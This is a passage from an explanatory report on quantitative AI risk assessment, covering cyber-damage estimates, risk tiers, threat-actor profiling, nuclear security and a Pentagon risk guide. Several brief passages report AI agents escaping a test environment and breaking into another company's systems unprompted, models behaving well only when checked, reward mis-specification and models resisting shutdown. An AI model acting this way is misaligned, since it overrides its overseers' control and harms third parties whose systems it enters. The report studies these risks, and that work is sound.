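The $10 million per successful attack is an average. Every attack might cost about that much, or 99 in 100 might cost $5 million and one might cost $505 million. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, the coding model raises the chance of at least one $505 million attack in a year from about 4% to 12%. A hospital group that could pay for several $5 million attacks might not survive a $505 million one.

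SaferAI's experts estimated average damage, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when estimating averages. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend modelling such events separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), does something similar for worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. It describes a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. When respondents assumed that AI had made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The respondents took the new capability as given, so these estimates are not forecasts of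 what AI would do.

SaferAI's cyber models measure all harm in dollars for simplicity, although an attack on a hospital or a power station can kill people. A profile can estimate deaths separately to avoid putting a price on those lives.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have tackled similar problems with *probabilistic risk assessment*, which became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and other industries. In a nuclear plant, analysts trace the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns this method into a framework for general-purpose AI, with a workbook for carrying it out.

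SaferAI began with known types of attack, but an assessor using the workbook begins with the AI system. They look for hazards in its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its tools allow it to do. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. This approach is more likely to find unfamiliar dangers, but it can also produce more scenarios than anyone has time to study, which is Murray and colleagues' main reservation about it.

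The framework asks for bands instead of exact figures, typically with each band covering a factor of ten. Its matrix has ten risk levels, which combine the likelihood of a harm, in bands of odds, with its severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Assessors can estimate the likelihood with this formula:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{capability})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse})$$

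Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the last two values were each three times too low, the true figure would be nearly 1 in 100. Wisakanto and colleagues think bands suit this level of knowledge better than a precise probability.

Bands have problems at their edges. Suppose one band covers yearly losses from $10 million to $100 million and the next covers $100 million to $1 billion. The coding model would move the hospital losses from the lower band to the upper one, but a further doubling to $256 million would not change the band. The full range of $32 million to $256 million spans both bands, so a profile that listed only one would overstate the certainty of the estimate.

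The workbook then combines the estimates for all assessed risks into a *report card*. Other documents produced during the assessment explain the reasoning, and decision-makers are supposed to weigh the card against other evidence and their own criteria for acceptable risk. The card is convenient for a regulator comparing many systems, but one who read only the card would not know which assumptions the ratings were based on.

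The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a plant's parts, but nobody can divide a neural network into such parts. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues compare it to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running, and they recommend leaving a generous margin for unforeseen dangers.

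### False precision

Numerical estimates are most open to criticism when they concern dangers with no historical record, such as loss of control. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, uses the term "pseudo-quantification" in its subtitle for numbers that make speculation look like measurement.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains why the probabilities of some unprecedented events are easier to estimate than others. Nobody has seen a very large asteroid hit the Earth, but there is evidence of past impacts, and scientists who use different methods arrive at similar figures. Without similar past events, the data can't show which of several rival models is right, so an estimate mostly reflects the analyst's choice of model. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that an analyst can't assign probabilities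 to events that nobody has thought of, and some harms from frontier AI may be among them.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an assessor could give a range instead of a single figure, such as a 25% to 50% chance that a model gives inaccurate information instead of 40%. But a regulator with a fixed threshold still has to decide which end of the range to use. The upper end is more cautious but may lead to unnecessary regulation. In the hospital example, the upper figure is eight times the lower. The choice depends on how the regulator weighs regulating too little against regulating too much, which the evidence can't settle, so the profile should give both figures.

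For high-stakes risks, Touzet and colleagues recommend a set of curves, following Paté-Cornell, with each curve showing the probability of different amounts of harm. Curves that are far apart show how little the assessors know. But assessors still need probabilities to draw the curves, so this method does not answer the objection that there is no good basis for assigning probabilities to some events.

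### Lohn's alternative to probability

Lohn's CSET paper *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of ignorance directly. His example is estimating the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

Judging by the three sides you have seen, the chance of a star is one in three. But you know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence in favour is 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. As many as four sides could have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you looked at those too, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

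For a catastrophe, Lohn would describe an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Then

$$\text{Belief}=C,\qquad \text{Plausibility}=1-N,\qquad \text{probability}=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

Suppose two experts both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the coding model will help disable a national payment system. The first has studied the system's defences closely, and her three numbers are 0.001, 0.999 and 0. The second knows very little about the system, and his three numbers are 0.0001, 0.0999 and 0.9. The Plausibility of an attack is 0.1% for the first expert and 90% for the second. A government might accept the risk on the first expert's advice, but if it had only the second's, it should pay someone to inspect the defences.

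Policymakers usually ask experts how likely an event is. To find out which kind of expert they are dealing with, they also need to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The answers can make a big difference when an analyst combines several opinions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, the result depends on which of two standard rules the analyst uses to handle their disagreement. One rule gives 4% for both Belief and Plausibility, while the other gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

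Lohn accepts that this is an important weakness, and that his method, like probability, is an attempt to "quantify the unknowable". Another difficulty is that a danger scores as more plausible the less anyone knows about it, so a government with ten poorly understood dangers might find that all of them score above 90%. The scores would show where research is needed but not which danger to deal with first.

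Lohn would still use probability for some risks. He thinks it often suits cyberattacks, which are common enough to provide statistics. His proposal therefore conflicts less with SaferAI's work on cybercrime than with attempts to put a single probability on human extinction.

### What rough numbers are good for

People who favour numerical estimates mostly accept that the first ones will be poor. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI researchers on the forum LessWrong, compares their work to a 1975 study of reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study attracted heavy criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But because it listed its assumptions, critics could challenge each one. The study also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had worried about. The 1979 accident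 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began with such faults. The commission later set a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes a similar case for *Bayesian networks*, diagrams that connect events by their conditional probabilities. SaferAI also uses them. Analysts can build one without any record of past catastrophes, but they have to state what would need to happen for a catastrophe to occur. Stating these conditions is useful even if the probabilities are guesses. For example, two people who disagree about whether a risk is "high" may find that they agree about the attackers' skill and disagree only about the hospital's backups.

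Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's post, doubted that adding up narrow estimates gives a good total. If attacks on hospitals became more profitable, more criminals would attempt them, and hospitals would then spend more on defence. A model that doubles the success rate but keeps the other numbers fixed misses both effects. He suggested asking experts directly about the total damage, since they could take such reactions into account. He also argued that experts might agree on every narrow question only because the organisers had already settled the difficult ones when they designed the model.

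The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. A single total also wouldn't show where the risk comes from. But they agreed that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they are static, and they would like to use both approaches and compare the results. That seems right, because if experts' direct estimate for the hospitals were $60 million and the model's were $128 million, the difference would be a good reason to look for something the model had left out.

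It is also easier to show that a number is wrong than that a word like "significant" is. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, somebody should review its assumptions. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks in which it also threatens to publish the stolen data. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. Proving that AI caused it would be harder, because AI models and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

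This defence is much weaker for loss of control. SaferAI's researchers seem to agree, since they are developing a more qualitative method for that risk.

### The Oxford meeting on risk tiers

Even good estimates need a rule that connects them to decisions. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss standard *risk tiers*, which are categories of expected harm, each with safeguards agreed in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the experts' conclusions.

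The tiers might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable". Where possible, each would correspond to an X% chance of Y harm, measured in deaths, money or something else. For example, the memo suggests people might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. The result is a grid of likelihood against severity, like the risk matrix the Pentagon uses.

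Assessors would place a model in a tier by tracing the path from its characteristics to the eventual harm, including the attackers' abilities and the setting in which people use the model. Companies can't find all of this out themselves. The memo suggests, for example, that governments are better placed to study malicious groups. Assessors would first classify a model before its main training begins, using a forecast of its capabilities, and would reclassify it at several points up to and after release.

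The participants thought cyberattacks would suit numerical tiers best. Cybersecurity has established methods and incident-reporting systems, and AI will probably cause small losses before it causes very large ones, which gives assessors a chance to correct their estimates. They were more doubtful about loss of control, because its possible outcomes vary so much in severity. Harm to fundamental rights or to the reliability of public information may never fit a numerical scale. The participants also saw a case for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, but thought the benefits would be even harder to measure.

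Because the estimates will be uncertain, the memo recommends a safety margin that grows with the severity of the tier. Suppose the "dangerous" tier begins at an expected loss of $100 million a year, and a new safeguard cuts the estimated success rate of attacks on hospitals from 8% to 5%, lowering the expected loss to $80 million. If the upper estimate of the success rate falls in proportion, from 16% to 10%, the loss could still be $160 million. With a suitable margin, the coding model would stay in the "dangerous" tier until its developer had better evidence about the success rate.

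Campos, Murray and Papadatos of SaferAI helped write the memo, as did Wisakanto, so its preference for numbers is not independent support for the methods described above, but their doubts about numbers are more telling. Where numbers won't work, they recommend tiers based on scenarios, in which the top tier is the complete disaster and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. If scenarios won't work either, they recommend using capabilities. For the internal version of the coding model, the top tier might be an agent that keeps operating after the company has tried to shut it down. An agent that breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would belong in a lower tier, and the company could act without first estimating the probability of the disaster.

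## What do national security analysts add to a risk profile?

The estimates for the hospitals depended on how many criminal groups attack them, how often they try and how good the defences are. No test of the coding model could provide those figures. National security analysts study attackers and their targets, and they often organise what they know with a three-term formula.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

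*Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, applies the formula to AI. It draws on workshops with more than 300 people. The federation is a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs.

$$\text{Risk}=\text{Threat}\times\text{Vulnerability}\times\text{Consequence}$$

*Threat* covers the people or organisations that could cause harm, and their intentions and capabilities. *Vulnerability* means the weaknesses that would let them succeed, whether in technology, institutions or the way people work with machines. *Consequence* is the resulting harm, including how long it lasts and how deeply it affects political and economic life.

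Threat and vulnerability together make up the likelihood in the simpler formula of likelihood times severity. An analyst can quantify threat as the chance of a serious attack in a given year. Vulnerability is then a conditional probability, the chance that the protective systems fail if somebody attacks, as in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010).

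The hypothetical attack on a national payment system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The table shows how an analyst might have reached that figure and what might change if state-backed groups began to use the coding model.

| Term | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: chance of a serious attempt in a year | 2% | 4% |
| Vulnerability: chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% |
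| Consequence: loss if it succeeds | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $600 million |

The threat rises because groups that wanted to attack but lacked the skill can now try. Vulnerability rises because the model finds flaws the system's engineers missed, and because attackers can write more convincing messages to deceive the staff. The consequence is worse because a faster attack reaches more banks before anyone can disconnect them. Each factor at most doubles, but together they make the expected loss six times as high.

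A shorter guide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, describes AI-enabled cyberattacks in much the same way and adds that even limited incidents can spread through connected systems. The NotPetya malware did this in 2017 without advanced AI, spreading automatically far beyond its original target and causing an estimated $10 billion or more in damage.

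Separating the terms also helps a government see where it can act. The federation gives the example of polio, where vaccination greatly reduced the risk although the virus still exists. Similarly, a country may be unable to change a hostile state's intentions, but it can build a backup payment system that keeps shops open.

### Why multiplying the terms can mislead

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can look for the weakest building. The National Research Council points out that intelligent adversaries exploit targets where vulnerability and consequences are high, so the threat to each target changes when defenders protect it. The council concluded that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequences, but that analysts can't calculate the risk from such adversaries by simply multiplying the three.

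In the hospital example, criminals using the coding model made 160 attempts a year, 8% succeeded, and the expected loss was $128 million. If half the hospitals improve their defences, cutting the success rate there to 2%, and the criminals still divide their attempts equally, the expected loss falls to $80 million. But if the criminals can tell which hospitals are better protected, they may move all their attempts to the others, and the loss will stay at $128 million. If everyone who would have attacked the protected hospitals gives up instead, the loss falls to $64 million. An assessor who assumes a fixed threat would therefore overstate the value of the defences if criminals switch targets and understate it if they are deterred.

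Averages can cause another error. Suppose amateurs make 90 attacks a year, of which 2% succeed and cost $1 million each. Professionals make only ten, but half succeed and cost $50 million each. The expected loss, in millions of dollars, is

$$90\times 0.02\times 1+10\times 0.5\times 50\approx 252$$

If the assessor instead averages the success rates and costs separately over all 100 attacks, they get 6.8% and $5.9 million. Multiplying these averages together, and then by 100 attacks, gives an expected loss of $40 million. This is too low because the most successful attackers also do the most damage.

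Cox (2008) warned in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that such problems could undermine the methods then used to decide which American infrastructure to protect. One alternative is *game theory*, which models attackers and defenders who choose their actions in response to each other. The National Research Council recommended exploring it, but said fully game-theoretic methods were not ready for problems of realistic complexity. A simpler option is to calculate the risk, ask how the attackers would respond to the planned defences, and then recalculate it.

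The Federation of American Scientists accepts the criticism and treats the formula as a rule of thumb. The formula still works well as a checklist, and an assessor can avoid the second error by keeping separate figures for each kind of attacker.

### What model testers usually don't know

The federation divides threat into intent and capability, and a hacking test measures only part of capability. A state's hackers might be able to disable a foreign payment system but have no wish to, perhaps because their own country's banks depend on it. Intelligence analysts look for evidence of such motives. They also know that states sometimes hide their involvement by acting through contractors or criminal groups, which gives a small group far more resources than it seems to have. But the National Research Council noted that intelligence reports rarely identify the attacker, target, method and timing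 of a planned attack.

Specialists also know which steps in a weapons programme are hardest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which novices who could use several language models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as those who had only ordinary internet search. This is a large uplift in knowledge, but research on past weapons programmes has found that such programmes also depend on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people acquire by doing the work. The trial, like OpenAI's study of biological threats, is therefore much weaker evidence about whether a novice could produce a weapon.

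A group that must complete a chain of steps can gain the most from help with the steps it is least likely to complete alone. If it already has an 80% chance of finding the information it needs, perfect answers from a model can multiply its overall chance of success by at most 1.25. If it has a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work, help with that step could raise its overall chance much more. The federation wants evaluations to use the government's best estimates of where the bottlenecks are and to measure how far AI removes them.

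People who inspect banks and power stations can judge how well these targets would withstand an attack. They may know whether anyone watches the network at night or whether the backups work. This knowledge would help an assessor interpret results from tests on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's simulated network, because it had no human defenders. Inspectors also overlook things. The National Research Council heard that one office in the US Department of Homeland Security focused so heavily on physical security that it would miss some other weaknesses.

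Analysts of international conflict know that a government's reaction can do more damage than the original event. Suppose the payment system fails during a dispute with a neighbouring state. The government can't tell whether the cause is the neighbour, a criminal group or a software fault, but its leaders fear that waiting will look weak. If they retaliate against the wrong country, they can't undo it, and the dispute may become an armed conflict. The federation worries that AI will leave less time to check such suspicions. It cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 disregarded a false missile warning from his country's satellites.

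Mistaken beliefs about AI could also contribute to a crisis. Governments can hardly verify what a rival's AI systems can do, and the rival may exaggerate to deter an attack. A government that believes the exaggeration might prepare for conflict. Testing the coding model would not reveal any of this, although escalation could account for most of the harm.

### Profiling attackers before release

Many developers describe the attackers they worry about only vaguely. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with little explanation. At least three of the policies did not describe the attackers at all. One of the more specific descriptions, from the company Magic, was of a malicious actor with three months, $1 million worth of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Testers can design an experiment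 around that description much more easily than around a term like "well-resourced".

Zhang, who wrote the paper for a master's degree at Tsinghua University, proposes describing every threat actor by six attributes, each with four or five levels, for a total of 29 levels. The proposal is mainly for developers of open-weight models, who have to think about attackers before release. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had published very little about the attackers they had in mind.

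The criminal group in the table is Zhang's example. The novice and the state are illustrations that use the lower and upper parts of the same scales.

| Attribute | Lone novice | Small criminal group | Leading state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types requests into an existing service | Builds tools and automated processes around a model | Retrains models or invents new methods |
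| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions | Has mastered the field |
| Organisational capacity | One person | Five people with an informal leader | More than 100 people in a lasting institution |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Purpose-built equipment | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
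| Time horizon | Up to a month | A day to a week | Six months or more |

Zhang took the attributes from earlier work on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, including a RAND study on protecting model weights from theft. Zhang also used past cases to help set some of the levels. For example, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its chemical weapons programme.

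The evidence for the time levels is weaker. It combines records of how long terrorists planned their attacks with records of how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed them. These records cover different stages of an operation, and Zhang treats them only as rough proxies.

The profile affects how a developer should test its model. For the novice, testers could check whether the model supplies the missing knowledge in response to ordinary prompts. For the criminal group, they could run several sessions in which the model helps people research a particular target. For the state, they would need experts, a large budget and versions of the model with extra training. They would measure how much time the model saves people who are already skilled. A developer that tested only with novices and ordinary prompts would learn very little about what a state could do with the model.

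A profile can also be uneven. Zhang's other example is a radicalised graduate researcher who has months to spare, scientific training and access to a university laboratory, but less than $1,000 and only basic experience with AI. The researcher would need help with planning, while the criminal group would need help with knowledge, even though someone might describe both as "moderately capable".

Assessors could disagree about which level fits a group. For example, Zhang places a criminal group that rents its infrastructure at a level meant for attackers who own and control theirs. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published list of criteria, but testing for agreement would require asking several assessors to classify the same group and comparing their answers. The six attributes describe what an attacker could do but leave out motive, so intelligence analysts would still have to judge who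 wants to do it.

Zhang suggests that developers publish their attacker profiles in their safety policies and explain in each model card how the tests matched those profiles. Outside auditors would check this and file the results in a public registry, with dangerous details removed. Medical researchers register their plans before a trial for a similar reason, since doing so makes it harder to change the research question after seeing the results.

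### The case of nuclear security

Specialists' knowledge makes a big difference to the assessment of risks to civilian nuclear security. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops for experts on AI and nuclear security. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises the early findings. The experts were most concerned about the theft of material usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that releases radiation.

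Both require access to a well-guarded place. Nuclear facilities use *defence in depth*, several independent layers of physical and digital protection, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the others. They also follow a *graded approach*, with the strictest security for the most dangerous material. Guards and cameras detect an intrusion, and barriers delay it long enough for a response force to arrive. The most critical digital controls may have no connection to outside networks.

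The main obstacle for a would-be attacker is obtaining nuclear material, and a model that explains nuclear physics does little to help with that. Suppose a facility has four independent barriers and an intruder has a 10% chance of getting past each one. The chance of getting past all four is 1 in 10,000. If a model doubles the intruder's chance at one barrier, the overall chance rises only to 1 in 5,000.

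That reassurance depends on the layers remaining independent. If the model doubled the intruder's chance at all four barriers, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 625. The experts flagged three capabilities that could have such a broad effect: combining scattered public information to reveal a facility's weaknesses, helping to plan a complex attack, and deceiving staff or manipulating systems with realistic false messages and data. All three depend on collecting and interpreting information, and nuclear operators have long relied partly on such information being hard to assemble.

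There is little evidence for any of these effects. The forum calls its findings preliminary, and its paper contains no test of how much a model would help. Details of facilities' defences are often secret, so developers struggle to design realistic tests or set sensible thresholds. It is also hard to identify knowledge that is dangerous only in a nuclear setting, since much of what an attacker would need applies to other critical infrastructure too. The workshops avoided some of the secrecy by excluding weapon design, so their findings can't show whether a model could help with that. The Federation of American Scientists thinks AI is unlikely to enable terrorists or other non-state groups to build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term. It is more concerned about attacks with radioactive material, which could cause panic and lasting economic damage even if few people died.

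The forum suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on models' capabilities. That view follows from what the experts said about access to material, but it is also convenient for AI companies, whose industry body published the paper. A regulator could reasonably ask for both, especially since the forum also suggests safeguards such as removing sensitive information from models.

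### Harm without an adversary

If threat is intent multiplied by capability, an incident that nobody intended has zero threat, and therefore zero risk under the formula. Yet in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without any human directing them to. Analysts who have spent their careers studying hostile states and terrorists could easily overlook this kind of danger, or assume that a human must be behind it.

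Two months earlier, the federation had argued that a weakness in how people train or supervise an AI system can itself create a threat. Training rewards a measurable result, such as a high score, which may differ from what the developer wants. A capable model may also learn to behave well only when somebody is checking. If the developer then gives the model passwords and access to important systems, the model is in much the same position as a disloyal employee. Security specialists already have methods for dealing with insiders, including limiting what each person can access, and many of these would also restrict an AI agent.

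How seriously to take this danger depends partly on one's view of AI. The federation contrasts people who see AI as a "normal technology" and think the main threat is still humans using it with those who expect it to gain "autonomous power" and become a threat itself. It acknowledges that experiments in which models resisted shutdown are open to dispute, because the researchers often created artificial situations that encouraged this.

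Accidents need different expertise. According to *normal accident theory*, serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and where failures spread quickly, even if nobody is careless. But researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that some organisations run dangerous operations safely for years by watching for small failures, learning from them and letting the staff closest to a problem stop work. The staff on call at OpenAI in June saw an alert and let the test continue, which suggests that stopping work is harder in practice than it sounds.

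An assessor can correct the formula by counting anything that could start the harm as a threat, whether or not it has intentions. The payment system's profile would then have separate entries for a hostile state, a software accident and an AI agent that exceeds its permissions. Someone other than an intelligence analyst should probably write the last two.

### Classified evidence

A government may know that a hostile group is looking for a way into the payment system, and that one of the system's defences doesn't work. It has good reasons to keep both facts secret, since publishing the first could expose an informant and publishing the second would help the attackers. But readers of the risk profile then see only a conclusion, such as "high likelihood", which they can't check.

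Official risk analysis can be weak. In 2010, a National Research Council review found that threat, vulnerability and consequence were generally suitable categories for organising information at the Department of Homeland Security. But it found that, except for natural disasters, none of the department's risk analysis methods were yet adequate for supporting decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested. The finding is old and concerns only one department, but it is a reason not to trust an estimate just because it comes from a security agency.

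Agencies and developers can also use secrecy to serve their own interests. An agency that wants a larger budget could cite alarming evidence that its critics are not allowed to see. A developer could withhold poor test results on national security grounds. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both states and companies have incentives to exaggerate what their AI can do, and sometimes to conceal it.

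The usual reply is that outsiders with security clearance can examine secret evidence. The federation wants the US government to clear AI experts before a crisis and to share warnings with other governments through classified and unclassified channels. It cites Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration as a good example of cooperation on nuclear safeguards. The National Academies, which published the 2010 review, also recommended careful documentation and independent outside peer review. These measures help, but cleared reviewers depend on the government for access and may be unable to explain their objections in public.

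Another reply is that much of the reasoning doesn't need to be secret. The Frontier Model Forum hopes to develop nuclear evaluations that use no classified information. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events that have never happened. It recommended working on smaller, testable parts of the problem. A government could publish how often the payment system's backup worked in exercises without revealing which attackers it expects.

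The profile should therefore state which estimates depend on classified evidence and who outside the agency has examined it. It could also give those estimates with and without that evidence. If the estimated chance of a successful attack is 1 in 1,000 based on public information alone and 1 in 200 with the classified evidence included, readers would at least know that most of the estimated risk depends on evidence they can't check.

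## How is risk assessed when armed forces use these models?

Armed forces are large users of frontier models. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform to all its service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform's first model was Google's Gemini, and staff can use it for research and writing, including with sensitive but unclassified information. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael on embedding the top frontier models into the workforce "at a rapid wartime pace".

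Some staff wanted clearer instructions before using the platform. One Air Force leader told DefenseScoop that they would not use it until the department specified the workflows it was for. A risk assessor would need the same information, because a chatbot that drafts leave forms poses very different risks from one that summarises reports of enemy movements.

The developer's own risk profile isn't enough to assess the risk of military use, because military customers reject some of the safeguards it relies on, such as refusals and the developer's power to withdraw the model. In a January 2026 memo quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can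 disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on.

This is reasonable because a commander can't rely on a tool that its supplier might switch off during a battle. But a profile that counted the supplier's power to withdraw the model as a safeguard would overstate how well protected the military version is. The armed forces would need their own safeguards, such as limits on what the model can access and records of what it does. The memorandum also requires companies to get the government's approval for material changes, which helps assessors because the version that staff use should be the one that was tested.

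### The Defense AI Guide on Risk

Suppose an army headquarters builds a planning assistant on a frontier model to read incoming reports and recommend routes for supply convoys. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a voluntary method for assessing such a tool. Its *Defense AI Guide on Risk* sorts risks into six groups, whose initials spell STOPES. The examples in the table are invented.

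| Group | What it covers | Example for the planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Communities, employment, public perceptions | Convoys repeatedly block a town's only road |
| Technological | Effects of a tool that fails or that somebody has tampered with | An enemy plants false reports in its data |
| Operational | Military operations, law, ethics, how people and machines work together | Staff accept a dangerous route without checking it |
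| Political | Government policy, legislation, international relations | An ally objects to the use of its intelligence |
| Economic | Funding, purchasing, labour | Only one company can maintain the tool |
| Sustainability | Environment, energy use, human security | The tool favours routes that use more fuel |

This is a much wider range than in most developers' frameworks. The guide also recommends starting with the data, then moving on to infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and finally the operation of the model. Assessors who neglect an earlier layer can't expect to control the risks in later ones. This is awkward for a headquarters that buys a commercial model, because it usually can't inspect the training data and so can't fully assess the first layer.

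To score the risks, the assessors first agree on what they will count as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence. They then estimate how likely each event is, using four bands:

| Band | Probability |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely | About 0–20% |
| Unlikely | About 21–50% |
| Likely | About 51–80% |
| Very likely | About 81–100% |

Assessors use a grid to score each risk by its likelihood and consequence. They then decide whether to accept the risk, transfer it to someone else, reduce it or avoid it, and score it again to find the residual risk. In the guide's example, a social risk that is likely and has an extreme consequence scores 12. A safeguard makes the event very unlikely but no less harmful, which lowers the score to 4.

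The assessors add up the scores in each group, before and after safeguards, so three technological risks scoring 1, 3 and 3 total 7. The decision-makers set their own limits. In the guide's example, they might accept a tool if every risk scores below 6, there is no risk of harm to people or the environment, and each group's total is below 30. If a tool exceeds the limits, the decision to field it should go to a higher level.

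One AI tool may also depend on another. The planning assistant might take its maps from a second AI system, for instance. The assessors estimate the strength of this link as a percentage, multiply it by the map system's residual score in each group, and add the result to the assistant's score. In the guide's example, a social score of 7 passes through a 30% link:

$$7\times 0.30=2.1$$

The dependent system's social score therefore rises by 2.1. If the systems depend on each other, the assessors do the calculation in both directions, and the two percentages can differ. Suppose the first system scores 7 and the second scores 10, and the first influences the second by 30% while the second influences the first by 70%. The second system's score rises to 12.1, but the first's doubles to 14, so the first system, which looked safer by itself, now has the higher score.

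### What the scores hide

The lowest likelihood band is so wide that an extreme outcome scores 4, below the illustrative limit of 6, whether its probability is 1% or 20%. A safeguard that cut the probability from 20% to 1% would be extremely valuable but wouldn't change the score, so a headquarters that judged safeguards by their effect on scores would have no reason to pay for it.

The condition of no harm to people prevents the worst result of this, because a tool that might kill someone fails the illustrative test however low its score. But no convoy-planning tool could meet that condition, and nor could ordinary equipment such as a lorry. Commanders who applied it strictly would send almost every operational tool to a higher level for approval, and the scores would make little difference. If they ignored it, they could approve a tool with a 20% chance of an extreme outcome.

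The guide's examples fit a rule in which the assessor numbers the bands from one to four and multiplies likelihood by consequence. Under that rule, an extreme event with a probability of 21% would score 8 instead of 4, which would put the tool over the limit.

The numbers are also only ranks. A score of 4 for an extreme consequence means it is worse than a major one, not that it is four times as bad as a minor one. A very likely minor harm and a very unlikely extreme harm would both score 4, even though their expected costs could be very different. If a minor harm costs $10,000 and has a 90% probability, its expected cost is $9,000. If an extreme harm costs $1 billion and has a 10% probability, its expected cost is $100 million.

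Adding the scores makes this worse. Seven very unlikely but extreme risks in one group would total 28, below the illustrative limit of 30. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 7% if each had a 1% chance, and 79% if each had a 20% chance. The total also depends on how finely the assessors divide the risks. A team that lists "the assistant recommends a mined road" and "the assistant recommends a flooded road" separately will get a higher total than one that lists only "the assistant recommends a dangerous road", so careful assessors could make their own tool look worse even though the convoy is in the same danger.

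The adjustment for linked systems adds another number that is hard to interpret. A 30% link could mean that the assistant uses the map system for 30% of its work, or that 30% of the map system's errors affect its recommendations. The guide doesn't define the link precisely enough to show which is meant, so two teams could reasonably choose different figures. It also handles correlated failures poorly, since two tools that run on the same model may fail at once even though neither depends on the other.

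The six groups are still useful because they would prompt a headquarters to ask about an ally's objections or its own dependence on one supplier, which a hacking test would never reveal. According to the guide, its questions are not criteria for approving or rejecting a tool. An assessor could keep the groups, replace "very unlikely" with several narrower bands, and report each extreme risk separately instead of adding it to the others.

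### The later guides

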